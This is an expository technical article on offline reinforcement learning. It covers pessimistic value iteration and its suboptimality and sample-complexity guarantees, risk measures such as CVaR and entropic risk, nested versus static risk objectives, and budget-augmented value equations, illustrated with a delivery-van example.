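# Risk-Aware and Distributionally Robust Objectives in Offline Value Learning: Which Guarantees Survive

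## Learning from a fixed dataset, and the guarantee that pessimism gives

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each action brings some reward and also changes the situation in which the next decision is made. The learner usually improves by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, it must instead find a good policy, or rule for choosing actions, from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their consequences, which somebody else collected using a different policy. It cannot interact with the environment to gather more data. Medicine, online advertising and industrial control all have such records, and experiments in these fields can be expensive or dangerous. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists offline learning, simulation and live interaction as the three standard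 ways of getting data. It attributes the special difficulty of offline learning to limited coverage and to the mismatch between the data and the policy that the learner is trying to find.

Most of the theory is about maximising average reward, but people who have to live with the result may want more than a good average. A risk-aware objective guards against bad luck, for instance by maximising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases. A distributionally robust objective guards against changes in the environment since the data were collected, by maximising the worst-case value over a set of possible dynamics. Whether we can optimise either objective from a fixed dataset and still prove that the learned policy performs well depends on how the proof works for average reward in an unchanged environment. That simpler problem is nearly solved when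 states and actions are few enough to list in a table, and its proof is short enough to go through step by step.

### States, actions and the backup

Suppose a small firm has one delivery van, which starts each month in one of three states, good, worn or broken. The owner has two actions, to drive the van or to send it to the garage. The firm receives a reward between 0 and 1 for the month, such as the share of orders delivered on time, and the van moves to its next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A decision problem with this structure is called a Markov decision process. A policy specifies, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. The policy that produced the firm's old records is called the behaviour policy.

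A reward t months ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of these weighted rewards. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the same sum when the owner first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. If monthly rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ) = 10. This number is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of months that matter.

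A backup updates a value using the reward and the estimated values of the next states. Suppose the current estimates are 6 for a good van, 5 for a worn one and 2 for a broken one. Driving a worn van earns 0.8 this month and leaves it worn with probability 0.7 and broken with probability 0.3, so the backup gives this action a Q-value of 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2) = 4.49. A month in the garage earns 0.3 and returns a good van, so its Q-value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.70. The larger Q-value becomes the new value of the worn state. Value iteration repeats this for every state. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the values converge, and the best policy is then to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

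### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

If the owner knew the true probabilities, the owner could stop there. Offline, the owner has to estimate them by averaging old records, sometimes very few, and taking the largest of several noisy averages introduces bias even when each average is unbiased.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) isolates the effect in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one decision. The noise in each reward is Gaussian with variance 1, so the sample average of an action with N(a) trials has variance 1/N(a). Suppose ten actions all have a true mean of 0. The expected value of the highest sample average is about 1.5 with one trial of each action and about 0.15 with a hundred trials of each. If nine of the actions have a hundred trials and the tenth has only one, the tenth has the highest average about 44%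 of the time, and its estimate in those cases averages roughly 0.9. It comes out highest so often because its average is the noisiest. Even if its true mean is −0.5, which makes it the worst choice, it still has the highest average about a quarter of the time.

The learner uses the same data to estimate each action's value and to choose an action. Its choice therefore depends on the errors in those estimates, and this dependence biases the chosen action's estimated value upward. Jin and colleagues call this spurious correlation. If the learner had fixed its policy before seeing the data, the errors would average out.

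Errors in the value estimates spread over many steps. An overrated action in the broken state raises the estimated value of being broken, and the next backup passes the excess to every state from which the van can break down. A policy that runs vans until they break down then starts to look reasonable. A learner with access to the environment would take the overrated action and collect evidence against it, but an offline learner cannot.

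### Too little data, bad luck and a changed world

The episode above comes from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty from lack of data. More records reduce it only if they contain the missing actions, and a consistent behaviour policy may almost never take those. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a standard machine-replacement problem with ten states of wear, where an agent either keeps the machine running or replaces it at a cost. The best risk-seeking policy replaces the machine only in the last two states, the best risk-neutral policy from the seventh state on, and the best risk-averse policy from the sixth. Records from the risk-averse policy therefore contain hardly any runs of a badly worn machine, apart from the occasional random action that Chenreddy and Delage mix in, and a bigger dataset from the same policy would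 be missing much the same data.

Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself. A worn van on the road breaks down in three months out of ten, and more records would make the estimate of that rate more precise but would not lower the rate. An owner who cannot survive a breakdown needs a different objective, one that gives bad outcomes extra weight, however much data is available.

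The dynamics at deployment may also differ from those that produced the dataset, which are called the nominal model. This happens if the firm takes on a hilly route and worn vans now break down five months in ten. More of the old records would then make matters slightly worse, because they would narrow the error bars around the wrong probability. The theory of Jin and colleagues assumes only one thing about the data, that they came from the same decision process in which the learned policy will act. They present this assumption as minimal, and it is for their purpose, but a change of dynamics violates it.

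Practical methods do not always separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Chenreddy and Delage object to the common practice of training an ensemble of Q-value estimates and trusting the lowest, partly because the ensemble's spread often mixes the two. A learner that mistakes randomness for ignorance will avoid a risky action with a high average return, even when the dataset documents that action well. The opposite mistake leads it to assign a probability to something it has never observed.

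### What a guarantee can mean

Every guarantee discussed here holds with probability at least 1−δ over the random draw of the dataset, for some small δ. Beyond that, the word "guarantee" refers to several quite different claims.

The weakest guarantee is a valid lower bound, which is a number, computable from the dataset, that the true value of the learned policy does not fall below. It helps the person who must decide whether to deploy the policy, but it can be uninformative. When rewards are between 0 and 1, 0 is always a valid lower bound, so a method that returns 0 for every policy meets the guarantee without learning anything.

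A suboptimality bound rules this out. It limits the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. A sample-complexity bound is the same statement turned round: it gives the number of records that suffices to bring the suboptimality below a chosen ε. If the suboptimality shrinks like √(M/N), where N is the number of records and M depends on the problem, then M/ε² records are enough. Neither statement tells anyone whether the method wastes data. For that one needs a matching lower bound, a proof that no method whatsoever can do with fewer records on the hardest problems of the class. When the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants and logarithms, the method is minimax-optimal. (Regret, in the usage of Chen and colleagues, is the reward that a learner forgoes over the course of live interaction, so in offline work the word fits only loosely.)

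The owner of the van can compute a lower bound from the records, but can't compute the suboptimality bound because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows. The suboptimality bound is a fact about the method.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Pessimism means lowering estimated values where data are scarce, so that they are lower bounds on the true values with high probability. For problems small enough to put in a table, the standard version is value iteration with lower confidence bounds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analysed one variant in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, and Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) analysed a sharper one in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*. With known rewards, the algorithm runs as follows.

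1. For each state s and action a, count the records N(s,a) in which the behaviour policy took a in s.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities P̂(s′|s,a) as the fraction of those records in which s′ came next. For a pair with no records, give every state the same probability; the penalty in the next step makes this choice irrelevant.
3. Choose a penalty b(s,a) that shrinks as 1/√N(s,a) and never exceeds 1/(1−γ), the largest value there is.
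4. Starting from zero everywhere, repeat the backup Q(s,a) ← max{ r(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − b(s,a), 0 }, where the sum runs over next states s′ and V(s′) is the largest current Q-value in s′.
5. In each state, take the action with the highest Q-value.

This procedure differs from the textbook one only in the subtracted penalty and the floor at zero. An untried action gets the full penalty and ends up with the value 0. Li and colleagues prove that, with their choice of penalty, the penalised backup still shrinks errors by the factor γ in each round. With γ = 0.9, a hundred rounds bring every Q-value to within 0.0003 of its final value. Jin and colleagues point out that the penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign flipped, so it steers the learner away from poorly known actions instead of towards them.

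With one state and one step, the procedure only compares the lower limits on each action's mean reward. Suppose action A has 400 trials with a mean reward of 0.60, and action B has 4 trials with a mean of 0.90. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, the true mean is within √(ln 40/(2n)) of the average of n trials with 95% probability. For A the margin is 0.068 and the lower limit is about 0.53. For B the margin is 0.68 and the lower limit is about 0.22. The pessimistic rule therefore chooses A, whose lower limit is higher, although the greedy rule would choose B for its higher observed mean.

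This may well be a mistake. If B's true mean is 0.90, the pessimistic rule gives up 0.30 on every decision. With more data, the rule would switch to B at its fourteenth trial if B's average stayed at 0.90. But an offline learner can't collect more data, and the four trials of B are also consistent with a true mean of 0.25.

### Why the loss stays below twice the penalties

The central theorem of Jin and colleagues bounds the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy by twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. Their setting has a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, which simplifies the algebra. Here Γₕ(s,a) is the penalty at step h, V̂ₕ and Q̂ₕ are the pessimistic estimates, and Vₕ*(s) is the best achievable value from step h on. E is the average over the next state s′ under the true probabilities.

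Everything rests on one condition: the penalties are wide enough, so that each backup with estimated probabilities lies within Γₕ(s,a) of the same backup with the true ones. The designer of the method has to arrange this, with Hoeffding's inequality or something better, and it holds with probability 1−δ. An estimate that is off by at most Γₕ in either direction, and from which the method then subtracts Γₕ, ends up too low by somewhere between nothing and 2Γₕ:

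0 ≤ r(s,a) + E[V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] − Q̂ₕ(s,a) ≤ 2Γₕ(s,a).

The left-hand inequality yields the valid lower bound. All values are zero after the last step. If V̂ₕ₊₁ does not exceed the learned policy's true value from step h+1 on, then V̂ₕ, the Q-estimate of the action that the policy takes at step h, does not exceed its true value from step h on. By induction back to the first step, the learned policy's expected return is at least V̂₁.

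The right-hand inequality limits how much the caution costs. Let a* be the action that the best policy takes in s. Because V̂ₕ(s) is the largest of the Q-estimates in s, it is at least as large as the estimate for a*, and so

Vₕ*(s) − V̂ₕ(s) ≤ E[Vₕ₊₁*(s′) − V̂ₕ₊₁(s′)] + 2Γₕ(s,a*).

The gap at step h is thus at most the average gap at step h+1 plus twice the penalty at step h. Applying this inequality at each later step bounds the gap at step 1 by twice the sum of the penalties, averaged over the states and actions that the best policy would visit in the true environment. The learned policy achieves at least V̂₁, so its suboptimality is at most this bound.

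The bound does not include penalties on actions that the best policy never takes, however large those penalties are, so the dataset can lack records of many bad actions without affecting the result. Plain value iteration lacks this protection, because overestimating the value of a single action in any state can lead the policy to choose it. For the same reason, the learned policy can beat the one that collected the data. If the owner usually made a poor choice with worn vans but made the right one often enough to leave a reasonable number of records, the records of the poor choices do no harm.

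In the two-action example, the strength of the guarantee depends heavily on which action is better. If A is better, the theorem limits the loss to 2 × 0.068, about 0.14. If B is better, the limit is 2 × 0.68 = 1.36, which is uninformative because it exceeds the range of rewards. Jin and colleagues also show that this part of the error is unavoidable. No method can reliably find the best policy where the data barely cover it.

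The argument only requires that the comparison policy be a fixed policy chosen without looking at the data, so it holds for any such policy, not just the best one. If the dataset covers a fairly good policy well and the best one hardly at all, the pessimistic policy is still provably almost as good as the fairly good one.

We could unroll the inequality because expectation is linear, which makes the average gap at the next step a difference of two averages. CVaR and related risk measures are not linear, which will matter later.

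### Coverage, and the price in records

To turn the sum of penalties into a number of records, one has to know how often the dataset visits the best policy's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a single ratio, the coverage coefficient

C* = max over (s,a) of d*(s,a) / dᵇ(s,a),

where d*(s,a) is the share of its (discounted) time that the best policy spends taking a in s, and dᵇ(s,a) is the share of such records in the dataset. If the best policy spends 30% of its time sending worn vans to the garage and only 3% of the records show a worn van going there, C* is at least 10. The smallest possible value is 1, which means that an expert who already followed the best policy produced the data. If the dataset lacks some pair that the best policy needs, C* is infinite and the bound is empty. Much of the earlier theory asked for a finite ratio for every policy at once, a far stronger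 demand, since the dataset then had to cover even the policies that nobody would want.

The coverage coefficient C* enters the proof through the counts. In a dataset of K episodes, the pair (s,a) occurs at step h about K·dᵇ(s,a) times, which is at least K·d*(s,a)/C*. Ignoring logarithms, a Hoeffding penalty is H/√N, so on the best policy's path it is at most H·√(C*/(K·d*(s,a))). Averaging over the S states with weights d*(s,a) gives H·√(C*/K) times the sum of the square roots of the weights. That sum is at most √S, because the S weights add up to 1. Each step therefore contributes at most H·√(S·C*/K), and summing over all H steps and doubling gives at most 2H²·√(S·C*/K). The number of states and the coverage coefficient enter this bound as a product. The number of actions does not appear, because the best policy takes only one action in each state.

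This outline omits the technical problem that the estimated values and the estimated probabilities come from the same records. Rashidinejad and colleagues handled it by using fresh data in each round, and with Hoeffding penalties they obtained a bound of S·C*/((1−γ)⁵ε²) records for the discounted problem. Li and colleagues removed two powers of the horizon from this bound. They removed one by reusing the whole dataset in every round, which required a more delicate proof, and the other by using a Bernstein penalty, which is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the next state's value instead of its largest possible range. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a review, describes a Hoeffding penalty of order H/√n as overly pessimistic, since the standard deviation never exceeds H and may be well below it. The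 Bernstein penalty helps over a long horizon because the variances that a fixed policy meets at successive steps add up, on average, to the variance of its total reward, so they cannot all be large.

The resulting rate is the benchmark for everything that follows. Up to logarithms, pessimistic value iteration finds a policy within ε of the best from

N ≈ S·C*/((1−γ)³ε²)

records, and Li and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form. They construct two decision processes so similar that, with fewer records than a constant times this number, every method has at least a one-in-eight chance of missing by more than ε on one of the two. The saving over the earlier bound is a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9 and of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Other methods had reached the same rate before, but only once the dataset was already enormous, of the order of S·C*/(1−γ)⁵ records in the best discounted case. Li and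 colleagues' guarantee holds at every level of accuracy, including datasets far too small to estimate the transition probabilities reliably.

For the van, with three states, C* = 10, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.5 on a scale that ends at 10, the formula gives 120,000 monthly records, which is ten thousand years of data from one van or one year from ten thousand vans. This leaves out the constant factors. Li and colleagues give a factor of about three million for the upper bound, which they describe as conservative, and 1/25,088 for the lower bound. The number of records known to suffice is therefore more than seventy billion times the number known to be necessary, even ignoring logarithmic factors. So the theorem doesn't help in deciding how many records to collect. It establishes how the requirement grows as the horizon gets longer or the coverage gets worse, and we can ask how risk or robustness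 changes that growth.

Real records come as whole episodes, in which each month depends on the last, but the discounted theorem assumes independent records. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Li and colleagues handle this dependence by splitting the episodes in half and using one half to decide how many records to keep from the other. The rate becomes H⁴·S·C*/ε². The extra power of H arises because the dynamics may differ from step to step, so the learner has to estimate each step separately. They also replace C* with a slightly smaller quantity, the clipped coefficient, which caps the numerator d*(s,a) at 1/S, so that a state-action pair the best policy visits constantly needs only a moderate share of the dataset.

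Pessimism is suboptimal for some datasets. In a bandit with C* below 2, the best action appears in more than half of the records, so a learner can copy the most frequent action. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the error of this rule falls exponentially with the number of records. With C* = 1.25 and 100 records, the error is below one in a billion, while the guarantee for pessimism, √(C*/N), is 0.11. They also prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal over the whole range of C* without some prior knowledge of where C* lies. In bandits with two or more contexts, however, pessimism is optimal throughout the range.

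The question is otherwise largely settled in the tabular setting with average reward. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the coverage coefficient as the right measure of difficulty. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) takes the rate of Li and colleagues as its minimax-optimal starting point. Chen and colleagues are slightly more cautious and say that the basic limits were settled only very recently, in several major models though not all.

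### Three combinations on a list of future work

Chenreddy and Delage work outside this well-studied area. Their method replaces the lowest of several Q-values with the worst case over a compact set of Q-value vectors. They support it with experiments but give no suboptimality bound. Three of the directions they name for future work concern the objective and its guarantee: building distributional robustness into how the sets are constructed, adopting risk-aware objectives, and proving generalisation and regret bounds under epistemic uncertainty.

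Each of these affects a different step of the proof above. With a risk-aware objective, the proof can no longer use the linearity of expectation, which Bahrami and colleagues note that existing risk-neutral analyses rely on. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty, that pessimism was well understood for average reward but nobody knew how to build a pessimistic estimate for risk measures in general. Distributional robustness removes the assumption that the data come from the process in which the policy will act, so the proof can no longer claim that the best policy's true path is the one to cover. A guarantee for sets of Q-values produced by a neural network has to begin earlier, with the condition that the penalties are wide enough. In a table, that condition follows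 from a count of records, but there is no such count for a network when no state appears twice in its data.

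## What risk measures do to the value equations

Risk measures such as CVaR give bad outcomes more weight than their probability, so they lack the linearity that the proof for average reward relies on. Before asking how many records are needed, we have to ask whether a value equation exists even when the dynamics are known perfectly. That depends on whether the risk measure applies once, to the total return, or again at every step. If it applies once, the obvious value equation is wrong, and so is a replacement that many algorithms used from 2015 onwards.

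### CVaR and its relatives

Suppose a return depends on two fair coin tosses. It is 10 or 6 if the first toss is heads and 4 or 0 if it is tails, so its mean is 5. CVaR at α = 1/2 is the average of the worst half of the outcomes, 4 and 0, which is 2. At α = 0.4, the worst 40% includes all of the probability of 0 and three fifths of the probability of 4, and the average falls to 1.5. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible outcome.

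Two formulas for CVaR matter in what follows. The variational formula turns it into a maximisation over a single number b:

CVaR_α(X) = max over b of { b − (1/α) E[(b − X)₊] },

where (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. We can think of b as a target. The formula credits the target in full and then charges 1/α for each unit by which the return falls short of it. For the two tosses with α = 1/2, a target of 4 has an average shortfall of 1 and scores 4 − 2 × 1 = 2. A target of 10 has an average shortfall of 5 and scores 0. The best target is always the α-quantile of the return, also known as the value-at-risk.

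The dual formula is a minimisation over weights:

CVaR_α(X) = min over ξ of E[ξX], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. An adversary can shift probability towards bad outcomes but cannot make any outcome more than 1/α times as likely as it was. At α = 1/2, the adversary doubles the probabilities of 4 and 0 and removes 10 and 6, which gives a mean of 2.

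CVaR is one member of a family that Aharon Ben-Tal and Marc Teboulle introduced in 1986, the optimized certainty equivalents (OCE):

OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] }.

The utility function u is concave and never decreases, with u(0) = 0 and slope 1 at zero. It values whatever the return adds to, or takes away from, a sure amount b. Wang and colleagues build their offline theory on this family because a change of u is enough to move between the common risk measures:

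| Risk measure | Utility u(t) | Value for the two tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | t | 5 |
| CVaR, α = 1/2 | −(1/α) · (−t)₊ | 2 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.5 | (1 − e^(−θt))/θ | 2.42 |
| Mean minus c times the variance, c = 0.1 | t − ct² up to t = 1/(2c), then constant | 3.7 |

Entropic risk also has the closed form −(1/θ) log E[e^(−θX)], which is close to the mean for small θ and to the worst case for large θ. The mean-variance utility flattens out because a plain quadratic would eventually decrease and penalize very good outcomes. The mean-variance risk measure is therefore exactly mean minus variance only when no return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2c).

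Every OCE is monotone (a return that is better in every case never scores worse) and translation invariant (adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the score). CVaR is also positively homogeneous (doubling all the stakes doubles the score). Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, list monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and concavity as the four axioms of a coherent risk measure. Entropic risk is not coherent because it lacks positive homogeneity. Doubling the stakes has the same effect as doubling θ and then doubling the score, so the effective θ depends on the size of the stakes, which discounting shrinks every month.

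### Once, or at every step

Static risk applies the measure ρ to the total return. Nested risk applies it again at each step, to the value of the next state:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + ρ(γV(s′)).

This is the old backup with ρ in place of the expectation. For the worn van, CVaR at 1/2 doubles the chance of a breakdown from 0.3 to 0.6. The next state is worth 2 after a breakdown and 5 otherwise, so its average value under these probabilities is 3.2, and the Q-value of driving drops from 4.49 to 0.8 + 0.9 × 3.2 = 3.68. The Q-value of the garage stays at 5.70 because the garage always leads to a good van.

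Much of the ordinary theory still holds. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most ε in every state, monotonicity and translation invariance keep the backed-up values within γε of each other, so value iteration converges as before. The best action depends only on the current state. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) proves this for entropic risk, with a policy that does not change over time.

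For the two tosses with α = 1/2, nested CVaR is 0, whereas static CVaR was 2. CVaR is 6 after the good toss and 0 after the bad one, and the CVaR of an even chance of 6 or 0 is 0. In the dual formula for nested CVaR, the adversary may double a probability at each toss, so over two tosses it can make the worst path four times as likely, and therefore certain. Over H steps the permitted factor is (1/α)^H. With ten fair tosses and α = 1/2, nested CVaR is the single worst of 1,024 sequences, while static CVaR is the average of the worst 512. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, call nested risk very conservative for this reason. Under static CVaR the product of the factors along a path cannot exceed 1/α, so the adversary cannot force the worst outcome at every step.

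Nested CVaR can also be higher than static CVaR, so it is not always a cautious substitute. Suppose a fair coin toss leads either to a sure 6 or to a gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 10 otherwise. At α = 1/2, the nested value is 5 and the static value is 4.5. To reach 4.5, the adversary must make the gamble half as likely and the zero within it four times as likely. Static CVaR allows this because it only requires the product of the two factors to be at most 1/α = 2. Nested CVaR applies that limit to each factor separately, which rules out the factor of four.

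The nested value also depends on when uncertainty is resolved. If one throw of a four-sided die decided between 10, 6, 4 and 0, the distribution of returns would be the same, but nested CVaR would be 2 instead of 0. Nested CVaR is therefore not law-invariant, meaning that it does not depend only on the distribution of returns. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introductory text, notes that losing this property has odd consequences for estimating the return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism that a nested score need not describe the lower tail of the return at all, which makes it hard to explain what the policy is protecting against.

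Entropic risk is a partial exception. Without discounting, its nested and static values are equal (both are 2.42 for the two tosses), because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials and the logarithm at one stage cancels the exponential at the next. With discounting, the values differ because the static objective behaves like a nested one whose θ shrinks by the factor γ each month. The best policy for the static objective therefore depends on the date as well as the state.

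A result for a related problem suggests that few static risk measures satisfy the ordinary value equation. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the transition probabilities are themselves random and the risk measure acts on that randomness. It shows that, among monotone, law-invariant measures, only the mean, the worst case and the best case do so. Luo and Delage cite this result to claim that static risk makes the best policy depend on history, with the same three exceptions. The claim holds for CVaR but is too strong for entropic risk, where the best action depends only on the current state and time step.

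### A policy that needs to remember

Suppose the objective is static CVaR at α = 1/2, and the first reward is 0 or 4 with equal chance. Whichever it is, the agent then chooses between a sure reward of 3 and an equal chance of 0 or 10.

An agent that always takes the sure 3 ends with 3 or 7, and the worse half of its outcomes averages 3. An agent that always gambles ends with 0, 4, 10 or 14, and the worse half averages 2. If the agent gambles with probability p, the worse half averages 3 − p. So no policy that ignores the first reward can do better than 3.

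If the agent gambles only after a first reward of 0, the return is 0 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/4, and 7 otherwise. The worst half of outcomes consists of the 0s and half of the 7s, with an average of 3.5. If the agent took the sure 3 instead, every return in the worst half would be 3. Gambling raises the average because half of those cases return 10 and leave the worst half, and 7s replace them. Wang and colleagues give a seven-state example of the same effect.

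The agent might not follow a plan that calls for more risk after a loss. Once the 0 has arrived, the CVaR of the gamble alone is 0, so the sure 3 is better under the same measure that made the gamble better at the start. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) recounts a theorem that only risk measures that iterate a static measure avoid it. With CVaR, one can therefore have a consistent plan or a score for the total return, but not both. The static optimum is a plan for an agent that commits to it at the start.

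### Keeping a budget

A policy that may depend on the whole history is hopeless to tabulate, since the number of histories grows exponentially. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that one extra number is enough. Their starting point is the variational formula. The best static CVaR is a maximum over policies and a maximum over targets, and two maxima can change places:

max over b of { b − (1/α) · min over policies of E[(b − return)₊] }.

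For a fixed target b, the inner problem is to minimise an average shortfall, which is an ordinary expectation. To compute the final shortfall, the agent needs to track how much of the target is left. This remaining budget starts at b and is updated to b − r after each reward r, or to (b − r)/γ with discounting. When the state includes the remaining budget, the usual value equation holds again, and the best policy needs no other memory. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) confirms that the best policy depends on the past only through the current state and the accumulated cost, and that it need not randomise.

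With a target of 7 in the example, a first reward of 0 leaves a budget of 7. The sure 3 would then fall short by 4 and the gamble by 3.5 on average, so the agent gambles. A first reward of 4 leaves a budget of 3, which the sure reward meets exactly. The average shortfall over both first rewards is 1.75, so the target scores 7 − 2 × 1.75 = 3.5. Any target from 3 to 6 scores 3, as does a target of 8. The score therefore has a plateau with a separate peak beyond it, and a hill-climbing method that starts from a low target can stop on the plateau with the memoryless policy.

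The same construction works for every OCE, with u(return − b) replacing the shortfall penalty, and Wang and colleagues use it for their static algorithm. It is convenient offline because the budget is updated by subtraction, so the learner still has to estimate only the original transition probabilities.

In some problems even the budget is unnecessary. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers an agent that decides only when to stop and receives a single reward when it does. No reward accumulates before then, so for a fixed target the best rule depends only on the time and the current state. An example is an owner deciding when to sell a van that earns no income in the meantime.

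The usual objection to adding the budget to the state is computational. Because the budget is continuous, a problem with three states becomes one with infinitely many, and the budget's range can be very large over a long horizon.

### Tracking the risk level instead

Chow and colleagues proposed a different extra variable, which always lies between 0 and 1. They started from a decomposition that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had derived from the dual formula:

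CVaR_α(Z) = min over ξ of Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(Z given s′).

The adversary multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/α, and the risk level for the rest of the path changes from α to αξ(s′). For the two tosses at α = 1/2, the adversary doubles the chance of the bad first toss, which raises the risk level after it to 1. The adversary then cannot reweight the second toss, so CVaR is the mean of 4 and 0, which is the correct static value of 2. Nested CVaR would reset the level to 1/2, and the adversary could also double the chance of a bad second toss.

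To find the best policy, Chow and colleagues added the risk level to the state and inserted a maximum over actions at each step:

V(s,y) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ · min over ξ of Σ P(s′|s,a) ξ(s′) V(s′, yξ(s′)) }.

They stated that the solution is the best achievable static CVaR at every risk level. They interpolated between a modest number of levels and solved path-planning problems on grids with thousands of states. The method became popular, and several later papers extended it or offered their own proofs.

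*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows by counterexample that the optimality claim is false. The process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 2 gives a reward of 10. In state 1, the agent makes its only decision, between a safe action with reward 0 and a risky action with reward −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. At α = 1/2, the safe action has a CVaR of 0 and the risky one −14, so the best possible value is 0, but the decomposition gives 4.

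The error is in the order of the moves. A real policy has to fix its action in state 1 before the adversary chooses the worst weights. If the policy takes the safe action, the adversary puts all the probability on state 1 and the value falls to 0. In the equation of Chow and colleagues, the adversary chooses first and the agent picks its action knowing the weights. If the adversary put everything on state 1, the agent would take the risky action, whose mean is 40, so the adversary stops at a probability of 0.6, where both actions give 4. No real policy can respond this way, because the weights are a device for computing CVaR and the agent never observes them. In general, letting the adversary choose first can raise the value but never lower it, and the two orders agree only if the problem has a saddle point, which Chow and colleagues had assumed.

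A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the equation is wrong even without discretisation. The error can affect the policy as well as the reported value. The two actions tie in state 1 at the adversary's chosen weights, and a program that breaks the tie towards the risky action returns a policy with a CVaR of −14 when 0 was available. For the problem with the sure 3 and the gamble, the same equation gives 29/7, about 4.14, although no policy exceeds 3.5.

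Hau and colleagues gave a new proof that the original decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy, provided that the policy's actions do not depend on the adversary's weights. They suspect that the error about optimisation persisted for so long because the decomposition works for evaluation. Value-at-risk has a similar decomposition that does work for optimisation, because it takes a maximum over risk levels, which can be swapped with the maximum over policies, whereas CVaR takes a minimum. The refutation also does not affect methods that use the remaining budget.

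Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, asked why the equation fails for some policies and not others. They proved that the value it assigns to a policy on the extended states is always at least the policy's true CVaR, so any error is an overestimate, which is the wrong direction for a method meant to guard against bad luck. The two values are equal exactly when every history can be assigned a risk level such that the levels reproduce the worst-case weights and also lead the policy to the actions it actually took. In their example, the worst-case weights require a level of 1 in a certain state, but the policy takes the relevant action there only at levels up to 0.5.

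They also found that one policy cannot always be optimal for all risk levels, however it is computed. In the same example, the best policies for α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with the same current level, 0.5, but each takes a different action there. A policy that depends only on the state and the current level cannot match all three. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level, which they say the budget method already requires.

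The budget method's inner problem, minimising the expected shortfall below a target, does not depend on α. One table over states and budgets therefore works for every risk level, and α only determines the starting target.

### Rewards at every step

The budget equation has its own defect in infinite-horizon problems. Only the final payment reflects the shortfall, and every earlier reward is zero. Without a final step, the backup only multiplies the next value by γ and averages it, so value iteration started from zero, the usual choice, stays at zero. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution of this equation. The true value function is unbounded because the shortfall grows without limit as the target rises. Value iteration is guaranteed to find it only when started from a narrow class of unbounded functions. A neural network or a table filled with zeros is not in that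 class.

Their remedy is to count the progress made towards the target instead of the shortfall left at the end. With b for the remaining budget, their backup (they write it in terms of −b) is

v(s,b) ← max over a of { b₊ − (b − r)₊ + γ E[v(s′, (b − r)/γ)] },

where r is the reward r(s,a). The new per-step reward, b₊ − (b − r)₊, is the amount by which r reduces the shortfall. If b is 7 and r is 4, the agent earns 4. If b is 3 and r is 10, it earns only 3, since the rest exceeds the target.

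The change does not alter the problem, because the new rewards telescope. The shortfall left after one step, discounted, is the shortfall at the start of the next, so all the intermediate terms cancel. Along any path the discounted new rewards add up to b₊ − (b − return)₊, which is the old objective plus a constant that depends only on the initial target. The best static CVaR is then

max over b of { b − b₊/α + v(s,b)/α }.

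In the earlier example, with a target of 7, the amount collected is 7 in three cases out of four and 0 in the other, which averages 5.25. The formula gives 7 − 14 + 10.5 = 3.5, the correct value.

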